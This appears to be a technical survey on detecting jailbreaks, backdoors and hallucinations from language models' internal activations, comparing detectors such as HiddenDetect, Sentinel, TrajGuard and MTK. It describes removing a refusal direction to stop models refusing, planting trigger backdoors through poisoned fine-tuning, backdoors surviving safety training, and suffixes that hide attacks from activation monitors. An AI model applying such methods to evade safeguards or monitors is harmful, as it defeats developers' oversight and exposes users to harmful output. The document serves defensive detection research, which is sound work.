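# Detecting jailbreaks, backdoors and hallucinations from a language model's internal activations, and whether one detector can cover all three

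## The three failures and what a hidden-state detector reads

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests and to answer questions truthfully, but both kinds of training sometimes fail. A jailbreak is a request phrased so that the model complies with something it would normally refuse. A backdoor is a behaviour installed by someone with access to the training process, and it stays dormant until a particular word, phrase or situation (the trigger) appears. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact, which can happen without an attacker.

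The output alone is often poor evidence, since an invented date looks just like a real one. Researchers have therefore built detectors for each of the three failures that use the model's activations, also called hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. Several groups now propose a common detector. Whether that can work depends on how similar the three failures are inside the model and on what "common" means.

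### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small open model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, the attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately. The MLP part often retrieves stored facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

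Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so for layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling steps:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here h′ₗ is the vector after the attention part adds its output. The running sum is called the residual stream. The vector at layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything the first 20 layers added, so subtracting one layer's vector from the next layer's gives the later layer's contribution.

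A language model works in two phases (*Stream2LLM*, 2026). In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In generation, it writes the answer one token at a time. In both phases, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last prompt token is the only one in the prompt with access to the whole request. Many detectors therefore read the activations at that position, including the one in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to detect all three failures. A detector that decides at prefill can block an answer before the user sees any of it. A detector that waits for generation has more to read, but the user may already have seen part of the answer by the time it decides.

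### From activations to an alarm

A 100-token prompt gives Llama-3-8B about 13 million residual-stream numbers, so the designer of a detector first has to discard most of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These detectors read a single layer from the middle of the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, chosen by cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, repeating with a different fifth held out each time, and keeping a layer that does well. Other designers read every layer because they expect different failures to show up at different depths.

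The designer then chooses features, such as the raw vectors, the differences between neighbouring layers, or a simple count of strongly active neurons. A scoring rule turns the features into one number. The simplest rule is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. It works to the extent that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues regard this correspondence as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

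If the probe scores every token, the designer also has to choose how to combine the scores. Averaging them dilutes the signal from a harmful request that takes up only fifty tokens of a very long document. Taking the maximum catches the request, but one odd token can then cause a false alarm. A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones, and that replacing averages with maximum-based rules helped.

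Finally, if the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm, refuses, or hands the case to a slower check. The whole process adds little compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Every such detector has two limits. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proves that activations add no information to the text that produced them, since a fixed model computes them from that text and nothing else. Anyone with the text, the model and unlimited computing power could do at least as well without a probe. Probes are useful in practice because the model has already turned the text into a form that a small classifier can use. The second limit is that probing is correlational, as Barez and colleagues stress. A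 probe that separates jailbreaks from ordinary questions may be detecting the model's reaction to an attack, or just prompt length if the jailbreaks in the training set were longer.

### Measuring a detector

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal case higher than a random normal one. Suppose a detector gives five normal prompts the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five jailbreaks the scores 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The jailbreak has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of a jailbreak and a normal prompt, so the AUC is 23/25, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector ranks cases backwards, which can happen on data unlike its training set.

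The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. With a threshold of 4.5, the detector catches all five jailbreaks and flags one of the five normal prompts. Its false-positive rate is 20% and its accuracy, the share of the ten prompts it classifies correctly, is 90%. With a threshold of 7.5, it flags no normal prompts but misses two jailbreaks, and its accuracy drops to 80%. The AUC is 0.92 at both thresholds. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of attacks. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

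A designer often decides what false-alarm rate is tolerable, then uses a calibration set of normal examples to choose a threshold that meets it. Small sets cannot support strict limits. If the threshold is the highest score among n independent normal examples, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% is 0.95ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, the minimum that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives. A 1% limit requires 299 examples by the same calculation. Neither sample size guarantees that the detector will catch any attacks. The kind of example also matters, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a jailbreak detector's behaviour may depend on its calibration data as well as the prompt.

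### What separates the three failures

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a standard vocabulary for attacks on AI. It defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user to get around restrictions on the output. The attacker changes only the prompt, not the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training. Some jailbreaks are role-play templates that anyone can paste in, and others end in a string of odd characters that a search program has optimised against the model. *Beyond AUROC* adds persuasion, repeated rewriting and translation into other languages. A filter that looks for strange text can catch the odd characters, but fluent persuasion contains little that it would flag. This is a large part of the case for looking inside the model.

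Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. The attacker plants instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email or a web page, and those instructions override the real task. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to applications that combine untrusted text and trusted instructions in one prompt. The planted task can be harmless in itself and nothing the model would refuse. Several "unified" detectors cover injections but not hallucinations.

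In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the model itself. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of such attacks, defines a backdoored model as one that answers ordinary prompts normally but gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a nonsense word, a topic such as "Discussing OpenAI", or a mention of the year 2024. Attackers usually poison the training data by mixing normal examples with examples that pair the trigger with the desired output. They then train the model to minimise L_clean + λ·L_backdoor, where each L measures the error on one kind of example and λ sets the weight of the backdoor term. Other attackers edit the model's weights directly.

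Li and colleagues also measured how much the effect of a backdoor trigger depends on the model. They installed five different backdoors in copies of Llama-2-13B-Chat, each meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on average 10% of the time without the trigger and 90% of the time with it. On the original, unpoisoned model, adding a trigger raised the rate only from 11% to 16%. Whether a prompt containing the trigger counts as normal or abnormal therefore depends on which model receives it. The experiment also shows that backdoors and jailbreaks can overlap, because the hidden behaviour here is itself a jailbreak.

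Hallucinations, unlike jailbreaks and backdoors, occur without an attacker. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and argue that ordinary training produces them even from error-free text. Birthdays follow no learnable pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training stages do not eliminate these errors, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess might earn a point.

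Missing knowledge causes only some hallucinations. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes errors in which the model has the relevant fact but a competing association overrides it. Other answers conflict with a document or instruction in the prompt, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classes as a failure of faithfulness, separate from conflicts with facts about the world. An adversary can provoke hallucinations with a deceptive context, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but most arise without an adversary. The NIST taxonomy excludes non-adversarial inaccuracy.

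| Failure | Where the cause lies | Adversary | What carries the label | When the abnormality can first show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The prompt | Yes | A prompt | Prefill |
| Backdoor | Altered weights plus a trigger | Yes | A prompt on a particular model | Prefill, once the model has read the trigger |
| Hallucination | Missing or misused knowledge | Not needed | An answer | Prefill for the risk of an error, generation for the error itself |

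A detector can catch a jailbreak as early as prefill, or later, while the model is writing its response. Models sometimes write harmful content and then append a disclaimer. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) takes this as a sign that the model still represents the content as harmful while writing it, and looks for that signal during generation.

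A hallucination detector measures different things depending on when it runs. Before the model writes anything, there is no answer to check, so *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains its probe to estimate the probability of an incorrect answer across all the answers the model might give. If the model gets a question right seven times in ten, the risk is 0.3, whichever answer it gives this time. *HaluNet* (2025) instead scores a particular answer, combining hidden states with how probable the model's words were and how uncertain it was between alternatives. Zhou and colleagues appended correct and incorrect answers to questions and had the model read the result. A detector trained that way learns to recognize the hidden states of a model reading a false answer, which may or may not match those of a model making one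 up.

### Three meanings of "unified"

Authors use "unified" or "general" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The weakest claim is that one method works for every failure. The designer extracts the same features for each failure, then trains a separate classifier on labelled examples of it. Zhou and colleagues' AbnorDetector is unified in this sense, with separate classifiers for jailbreaks, backdoors and hallucinations. Success would show that activations contain usable evidence of all three failures, but not that the evidence is the same in each case. The operator would also still need labelled examples of a failure before being able to detect it.

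A stronger claim is that one classifier, trained on a pool of different failures, can flag them all. *SALLIE* (2026) does this for jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images, putting both into a single malicious class. But both are attacks through the input, and their labels apply to prompts. Adding hallucinations to the pool would mix labels on prompts with labels on answers. Even if a pooled classifier scored well, it might have learned several unrelated patterns, and there would then be no particular reason to expect it to catch a failure that was missing from the pool.

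The most ambitious approach uses no abnormal examples. The designer fits a single score to normal data and treats any large departure as suspect, whatever the cause. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) does this with 200 clean examples and covers backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections, but not hallucinations. Such a detector could in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it can only detect failures that make the model's processing unusual. That is plausible for a backdoor trigger or an optimised jailbreak suffix. It is much less clear for hallucinations. If Kalai and colleagues are right that hallucinations come from ordinary training and ordinary guessing, a model that invents a birthday may be processing the question normally.

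## How a jailbreak changes a model's activations

A safety-trained model refuses a plainly dangerous request but answers the same request inside a successful jailbreak. Its activations must differ between the two cases, because they determine the answer. In 2024 researchers found a direction in the residual stream that controls whether the model refuses, which is a good candidate for part of the difference.

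### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a set of harmful instructions, H, and a set of harmless ones, B. They recorded the residual-stream vector near the end of each prompt, averaged the vectors within each set, and subtracted one average from the other. For layer ℓ:

rₗ = (1/|H|) Σ_{x∈H} hₗ(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} hₗ(x)

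Averaging mostly cancels out differences in topic and wording, so the result reflects what separates the two sets. The calculation gives a candidate for every layer and for several token positions, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best switched refusal on and off.

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The dot product r̂·h measures how far an activation h extends along that direction. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference r is then (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). An average harmful instruction extends 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 units along the direction, and an average harmless one extends 1.4.

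Two edits test whether the direction matters to the model's behaviour:

removing it: h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

adding it: h′ = h + α r̂

Removing the direction sets the activation vector's component along r̂ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, this stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing the activations changed the behaviour. It is still unclear what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues point out that it might be something like harm or danger, which then leads to refusal.

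Jailbreaks weaken this signal. Researchers usually measure it with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that the similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction falls markedly when the prompt is a jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues appended either an optimised adversarial suffix or, as a control, a random suffix of the same length to harmful instructions. Both suffixes look like gibberish, but only the optimised one reduced the refusal signal to about the level of harmless prompts.

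Refusal seems to involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differ. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the question is too vague. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control refusal.

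The original recipe is also ambiguous, because safety-trained models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones. The two sets therefore differ both in harmfulness and in what the model is about to do. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) avoids part of the problem by contrasting prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. To separate the two properties properly, researchers also need harmful instructions that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

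### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the model's activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few tokens later because chat software adds formatting tokens after the user's text. Activations for the accepted harmful instructions clustered with those for other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but with those for other instructions the model went on to accept at the end of the prompt.

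A second experiment tested whether the two signals have different effects. The researchers appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, worded so that the model would answer "Certainly" for a harmful prompt and "No" for a harmless one. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless prompt changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same edit makes a model refuse when no question is appended. In this literature, "recognition" of harm means only that the activations carry a harmfulness signal, not that the model is aware of the harm.

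A jailbreak can suppress refusal while leaving this signal readable for several reasons. First, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers, where shifting the activations along one direction barely changes their position along the other. Second, the model processes text in order, so a suffix cannot change the activations of the request before it, only how later positions use them. Third, an attacker who wants a useful answer still needs the model to understand the request.

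However, some jailbreaks suppress the harm signal. Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals at the prompt for three types of attack. Asking the model to play an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Disguising the request as a coding task suppressed both. Automated rewriting of the request suppressed the harm signal, but the refusal signal stayed active and the model still complied. This last result is evidence against the simple account in which a strong refusal signal produces a refusal.

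An earlier comparison, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), also found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most models, and lowered it much more in Vicuna 13B than in MPT 7B. The attacks that lowered it most were not the most successful. A detector that measures the harm signal only at the end of the prompt should therefore do well on some attacks and badly on others.

The signal often returns once the model starts to answer. When Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the response, the activations for persona attacks and rewritten requests resembled those for ordinary harmful responses. The coding disguise produced a weaker signal that was still distinct from benign text. Part of the signal may reflect the harmful words already written, because the researchers derived the direction for responses by comparing harmful responses with benign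 ones. That would weaken the claim that the model recognised the harm all along, but a detector can use the signal either way.

Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal in the prompt's activations to build a detector called Latent Guard. On persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to moderate text. The signal also remained after fine-tuning taught the model to accept harmful instructions. But a post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* notes that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, so a direction fitted to one kind of harm may miss another.

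A signal that can be read from a model's activations may still be unsafe to use for controlling the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a monitor of the harm signal caught every attacked harmful prompt in the test with no false alarms. Adding the signal's direction to the activations restored refusal on 71–83% of harmful prompts at best, and at those settings the model also refused 40–50% of benign prompts.

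### Four detectors

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), designed for models that accept images as well as text, relies most directly on signs of refusal. A model normally converts its final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. HiddenDetect applies the same conversion to intermediate layers and measures how closely the scores match a list of words typical of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "illegal". It then adds up the match across the layers where safe and unsafe examples differ most. Choosing those layers takes only six examples of each kind, and the method needs no trained classifier.

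Jiang and colleagues' detector had an average AUC over four test sets of 0.922 on LLaVA, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. On LLaVA, its AUC reached 0.997 on one set of image-based attacks, but the benign examples came from a different benchmark and so could differ from the attacks in many ways. It fell to 0.868 on XSTest, a text-only set that includes safe questions written to look dangerous. Jiang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks, especially those with images, weakened the refusal signal and made it peak in later layers, so a detector that flags prompts when the signal is strong could miss them.

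Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, instead train a small neural network on the last prompt token's activations at every layer. Their detector, Sentinel, combines the layers in four steps:

1. Train one probe per layer and discard the layers with a low AUC.
2. Run the remaining probes on harmful prompts disguised in various ways.
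3. Drop any layer whose pattern of scores closely resembles that of a better layer already chosen.
4. Train a final classifier on the activations of the layers that are left.

For Qwen2.5-7B this leaves layers 1, 3, 6, 8, 14 and 20. They are deliberately spread out because, on Qwen3-4B, early layers detected most harmful requests that followed a fictional introduction, while the last layers missed most of them. Liu, He and colleagues interpret such patterns as later layers overriding a safety signal that earlier layers had computed.

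Reported probe accuracy is as high as 99%, and Sentinel's is more than 94% under adversarial attack. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sentinel averaged 93% accuracy over four test sets, while the model itself averaged 72% when asked to judge the same prompts. However, the 1,000 harmful training examples were all sexually explicit prompts, and the 1,000 benign ones were descriptions of home scenes with a similar structure. On the test set that mixed tweets, harmful instructions and synthetic examples, Sentinel's AUC was only 0.723, about the same as the model's own judgment at 0.727.

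Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, look for patterns across many prompts at once. For each layer they stack the activations into a three-dimensional block X, indexed by prompt, token position and place in the vector. They then approximate the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ, for r = 1 to 20

Here aᵣ gives the strength of pattern r in each prompt, bᵣ its profile over token positions, and cᵣ its profile over the vector. The symbol ∘ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the others. Each prompt ends up with 20 numbers, which a small classifier uses to label it as a jailbreak or as benign.

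The classifier separated the two classes well from the early layers onwards in all eight models tested. The paper's best-known figures come from a separate experiment. Using a copy of Llama-3.1-8B without its safety mechanisms, Kadali and Papalexakis skipped the layers that looked most affected by a jailbreak. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts. Garbled output counted as a successful block. The attacks were mostly personas, role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, and none used optimised suffixes.

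TrajGuard waits for the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, use 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions to fit two clusters of activations in each of eight layers. As the model writes, the detector computes for each token and layer

risk = distance to the benign cluster − distance to the malicious cluster

with each distance scaled to the spread of its cluster. It smooths the risk over eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, averages across layers, and blends the result with the previous score. If the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses. The model then receives the prompt and the partial answer and judges whether they are safe. If so, the score resets and writing resumes.

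Liu, Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate of 95% across 12 types of attack and four models. The attacks already failed 35% of the time on average without a defence, so the defence lowered their success rate from 65% to about 5%. Most interceptions came after 18 to 33 tokens, but nested fictional scenarios took about 86. Encrypted requests were the hardest to stop, with about 14% still succeeding.

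The final judgment prevents many false alarms. The false-positive rate rose by 18.4 percentage points on Vicuna-7B without it, compared with at most 1.5 points when it was included. TrajGuard's low false-positive rate therefore depends on both stages of the system, not on the activations alone.

### Harmful content, adversarial framing or unusual text

A detector that separates jailbreaks from everyday questions could be detecting a harmful request, a device for getting around the rules (such as a persona or a claim of authority), or odd text (such as a string of random characters). Many jailbreaks have all three properties and most ordinary questions have none, so a high AUC on that comparison doesn't show which property the detector is detecting. Testing it on control prompts that have only one of the properties can show this.

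| Control prompt | Detector of harmful content | Detector of adversarial framing | Detector of unusual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, plainly worded | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Harmless question inside a fluent jailbreak template | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Harmless question followed by random characters | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

Real detectors will often respond to several properties of a prompt at once, so how strongly they respond to each matters more than whether they respond at all. The prompts being compared also need to be matched for length. Safe questions that contain alarming words, like those in XSTest, provide another check. A detector that flags them may be responding mostly to vocabulary and only a little to what the user wants.

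The distinction changes how to interpret the four detectors. Sentinel is trained to distinguish explicit content from innocuous content, so it mainly detects harmful content. Its probes already work well after the first layer, which suggests that they rely a good deal on vocabulary.

Kadali and Papalexakis compare jailbreaks with benign prompts, not with plain harmful requests. Their classifier also separates the two in base models, which have not been trained to refuse, so in those models it must be using content, framing or style rather than suppressed refusal. Framing is a likely explanation because most of the attacks have a recognisable format. HiddenDetect and TrajGuard lean towards detecting harmful content, because both use plain harmful requests as examples of what to flag.

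*Beyond AUROC* provides a particularly informative control by taking the suffix off an attack. It tests MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics), a detector that compares a prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious examples at each layer. Imagine ranking all 1,600 examples by how close their activations are to the prompt's. MTK finds the k nearest benign examples and computes their average rank:

rank feature = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ mⱼ

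where mⱼ is the number of malicious examples closer than the j-th benign one. If the nearest neighbours are all benign, the value is (k + 1)/2, the minimum. MTK then flags prompts for which the sequence of values across layers looks unusual.

The researchers combined 850 different harmful requests with an attack template and an optimised suffix. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, MTK caught 0.7% of these prompts on Llama-3 and 11% on Llama-2. Without the suffix, it caught 97% and 94%. On these two models, the suffix hid harmful requests that MTK could otherwise detect. With or without the suffix, MTK caught nearly all the prompts on Mistral and missed nearly all of them on Vicuna.

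Perplexity filters, which detect unusual text, have the opposite strengths. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and the filter needs no access to the activations of the model under attack. Even with false positives limited to about 1%, it caught every prompt in the original version of this suffix attack on three of the four models. It did much worse on fluent attacks. It therefore makes sense to combine the two kinds of detector, but a good combined score would not show that the activations contain a general jailbreak signal.

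### Performance at realistic false-alarm rates

Most of these papers report AUC or accuracy on their own test sets. A detector on a public chatbot has to keep false alarms rare even though users' prompts are messy, varied and sometimes rude. *Beyond AUROC* compares four internal detectors under these conditions, on four chat models and 12 families of attack. The detectors are MTK, HiddenDetect, a linear probe, and GradSafe, which uses gradients (how the model's weights would change in training) instead of activations.

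Thresholds set on curated prompts caused more false alarms on real users' prompts. With a threshold chosen to flag 5% of curated instructions, MTK flagged 12–27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model, and the linear probe flagged 12–20%. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to around 5% but caused more missed attacks. MTK's average detection rate was then 55–74%.

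At a 1% limit, the results were much worse. The table gives the average AUC over the 12 attack families, then the average share of attacks caught.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 / 13% | 0.962 / 17% | 0.943 / 16% | 0.912 / 37% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 / 22% | 0.947 / 20% | 0.786 / 18% | 0.806 / 21% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 / 8% | 0.591 / 1% | 0.626 / 1% | 0.930 / 27% |
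| Linear probe | 0.950 / 36% | 0.938 / 42% | 0.881 / 29% | 0.889 / 19% |
| Perplexity | 0.574 / 17% | 0.595 / 16% | 0.588 / 12% | 0.521 / 9% |

No internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average. On Llama-2, perplexity caught more attacks than MTK, even though its AUC was not far above chance and MTK's was 0.935. This can happen because AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag too many harmless prompts to be usable. Perplexity does not separate most attacks well from harmless prompts, but it gives a few families of attacks scores extreme enough to exceed a strict threshold.

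The opposite can happen when a family's scores bunch together just below the threshold. For the original suffix attack on Llama-2, MTK caught 11% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%, so slightly different calibration data could determine whether it misses most of these attacks or catches them all.

HiddenDetect seems to fail differently on Llama-3, where its AUC for the suffix attack was 0.09, meaning that the attacks nearly always scored lower than harmless prompts. This would happen if the suffix suppressed the refusal signal that HiddenDetect measures, but the experiment did not test that explanation directly. *Beyond AUROC* also used a text-only adaptation of a detector designed for images and text, so a version tuned to Llama-3 might do better.

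The comparison leaves out Sentinel, TrajGuard and the tensor method, whose published figures may not hold up on the same traffic. It may also overstate how well the included detectors work, because the attackers used published prompts and did not try to evade detection. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the model and TrajGuard could try to optimise against both.

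Catching an attack prompt does not always prevent harm, because some attacks do not produce a harmful answer. *TERM* (2026), which follows activations during generation, notes that its labels record that a prompt came from an attack but do not establish that the answer was harmful. In a manual check for *Beyond AUROC*, only 3 of 40 answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful met a stricter test of whether anyone could act on them. Some missed attacks would therefore have done little damage.

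Adding examples of a missed attack to the detector's reference set improved detection of that attack on one model but reduced it on another. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling the suffix attack, then set the threshold again. On Llama-3, detection of the suffix attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of the suffix attack fell from 44% to 32%, and detection of the others fell from 47% to 10%.

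## How a triggered backdoor changes a model's activations

A backdoor lies partly in the model's altered weights, so the prompt that triggers it can be harmless in itself. A detector therefore has to evaluate the prompt and the weights together.

Backdoors are a practical threat to anyone who downloads models or training data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

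### How training links a trigger to a behaviour

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) followed a typical procedure, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 16 passes over 1,000 examples, about a tenth of them poisoned. They installed three backdoors this way, each in a separate copy of the model. The first makes the model label world news as sports when a particular sentence appears. The second makes it refuse any request that starts with "Current year: 2024". The third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO" anywhere.

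Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on all the examples together. The training data pairs an ordinary question with an ordinary answer, but pairs the same question with a refusal when "Current year: 2024" comes before it. The two prompts differ only in the trigger, so the model can fit both examples only by computing something that depends on it. Training on the clean examples doesn't discourage this, because they never contain the trigger.

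Later training often leaves the backdoor in place for much the same reason. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the unsafe behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

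A backdoor's trigger can be the style or length of a prompt rather than a strange word or fixed phrase. *Can We Find Whether Models Have Been Backdoored* includes a backdoor that responds to any prompt written in heavy Gen Z slang. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the prompt's length. The researchers estimated how much each token contributed to the model's output. For a conventional backdoor triggered by "cf", the contribution was concentrated on that token. For the length backdoor, it was spread over the text around and after the point where the prompt became long enough to trigger it. A filter for odd text would miss such a prompt because none of its words are suspicious.

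### From the trigger to the behaviour

Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer's activations at the last prompt token to separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% from the first layer onwards. This alone is weak evidence of an active backdoor, because the two sets of prompts contain different words. A clean model's activations would differ too, and an early-layer classifier may simply recognise the trigger text. How well the classifiers transferred between layers is more informative. Those trained on an early layer worked mainly on neighbouring layers, whereas those trained on layers after 17 worked on one another's layers. The model's representation of the trigger therefore seems to change across the earlier layers and stay similar after layer 17.

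To find out which parts of the model matter, the researchers looked at attention heads. Each layer's attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. These models have roughly a thousand heads in total. For each one, the researchers averaged its output over triggered prompts, substituted that average while the model processed a clean prompt, and measured how much likelier the attacker's answer became:

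effect = P(y′ | x, head output replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

Here x is the clean prompt, y′ is the attacker's answer and n is the number of tokens in that answer. Most heads had almost no effect. The researchers then switched off the 32 most influential heads, about 3% of the total. In a separate test, they summed the average outputs of those 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector", then added it to or subtracted it from a single activation. The table shows how often the backdoor behaviour appeared, with the vector applied at the layer where it worked best.

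| Model and backdoor | Trigger present | Trigger present, 32 heads off | Trigger present, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

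According to the paper's abstract, removing about 3% of heads cuts the success rate by over 90%, but this holds for only two of the six cases. The result for the vector is stronger, because adding it produced the attacker's behaviour with no trigger in the prompt, while vectors built from random heads almost never did. The vector worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27.

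The attack success rate can also overstate how completely a backdoor has been removed. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture* reproduces the experiments and points out that the metric checks for one exact output. A model that switches from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry" counts as free of the backdoor, although it is still refusing.

Other studies have found signs of triggers in the attention heads. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that heads become unusually similar to one another when a trigger is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, also found distinctive patterns in attention and in the model's next-word probabilities.

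A backdoor trigger may act through attention heads that the model already uses for something else. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch language when they read a trigger. They compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two lists shared three to six heads, or 18% to 43% of the distinct heads across both lists. If a trigger for French mostly activates the heads the model normally uses to produce French, many of the resulting activations will look like those of a normal French conversation, even though nobody asked for French.

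### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

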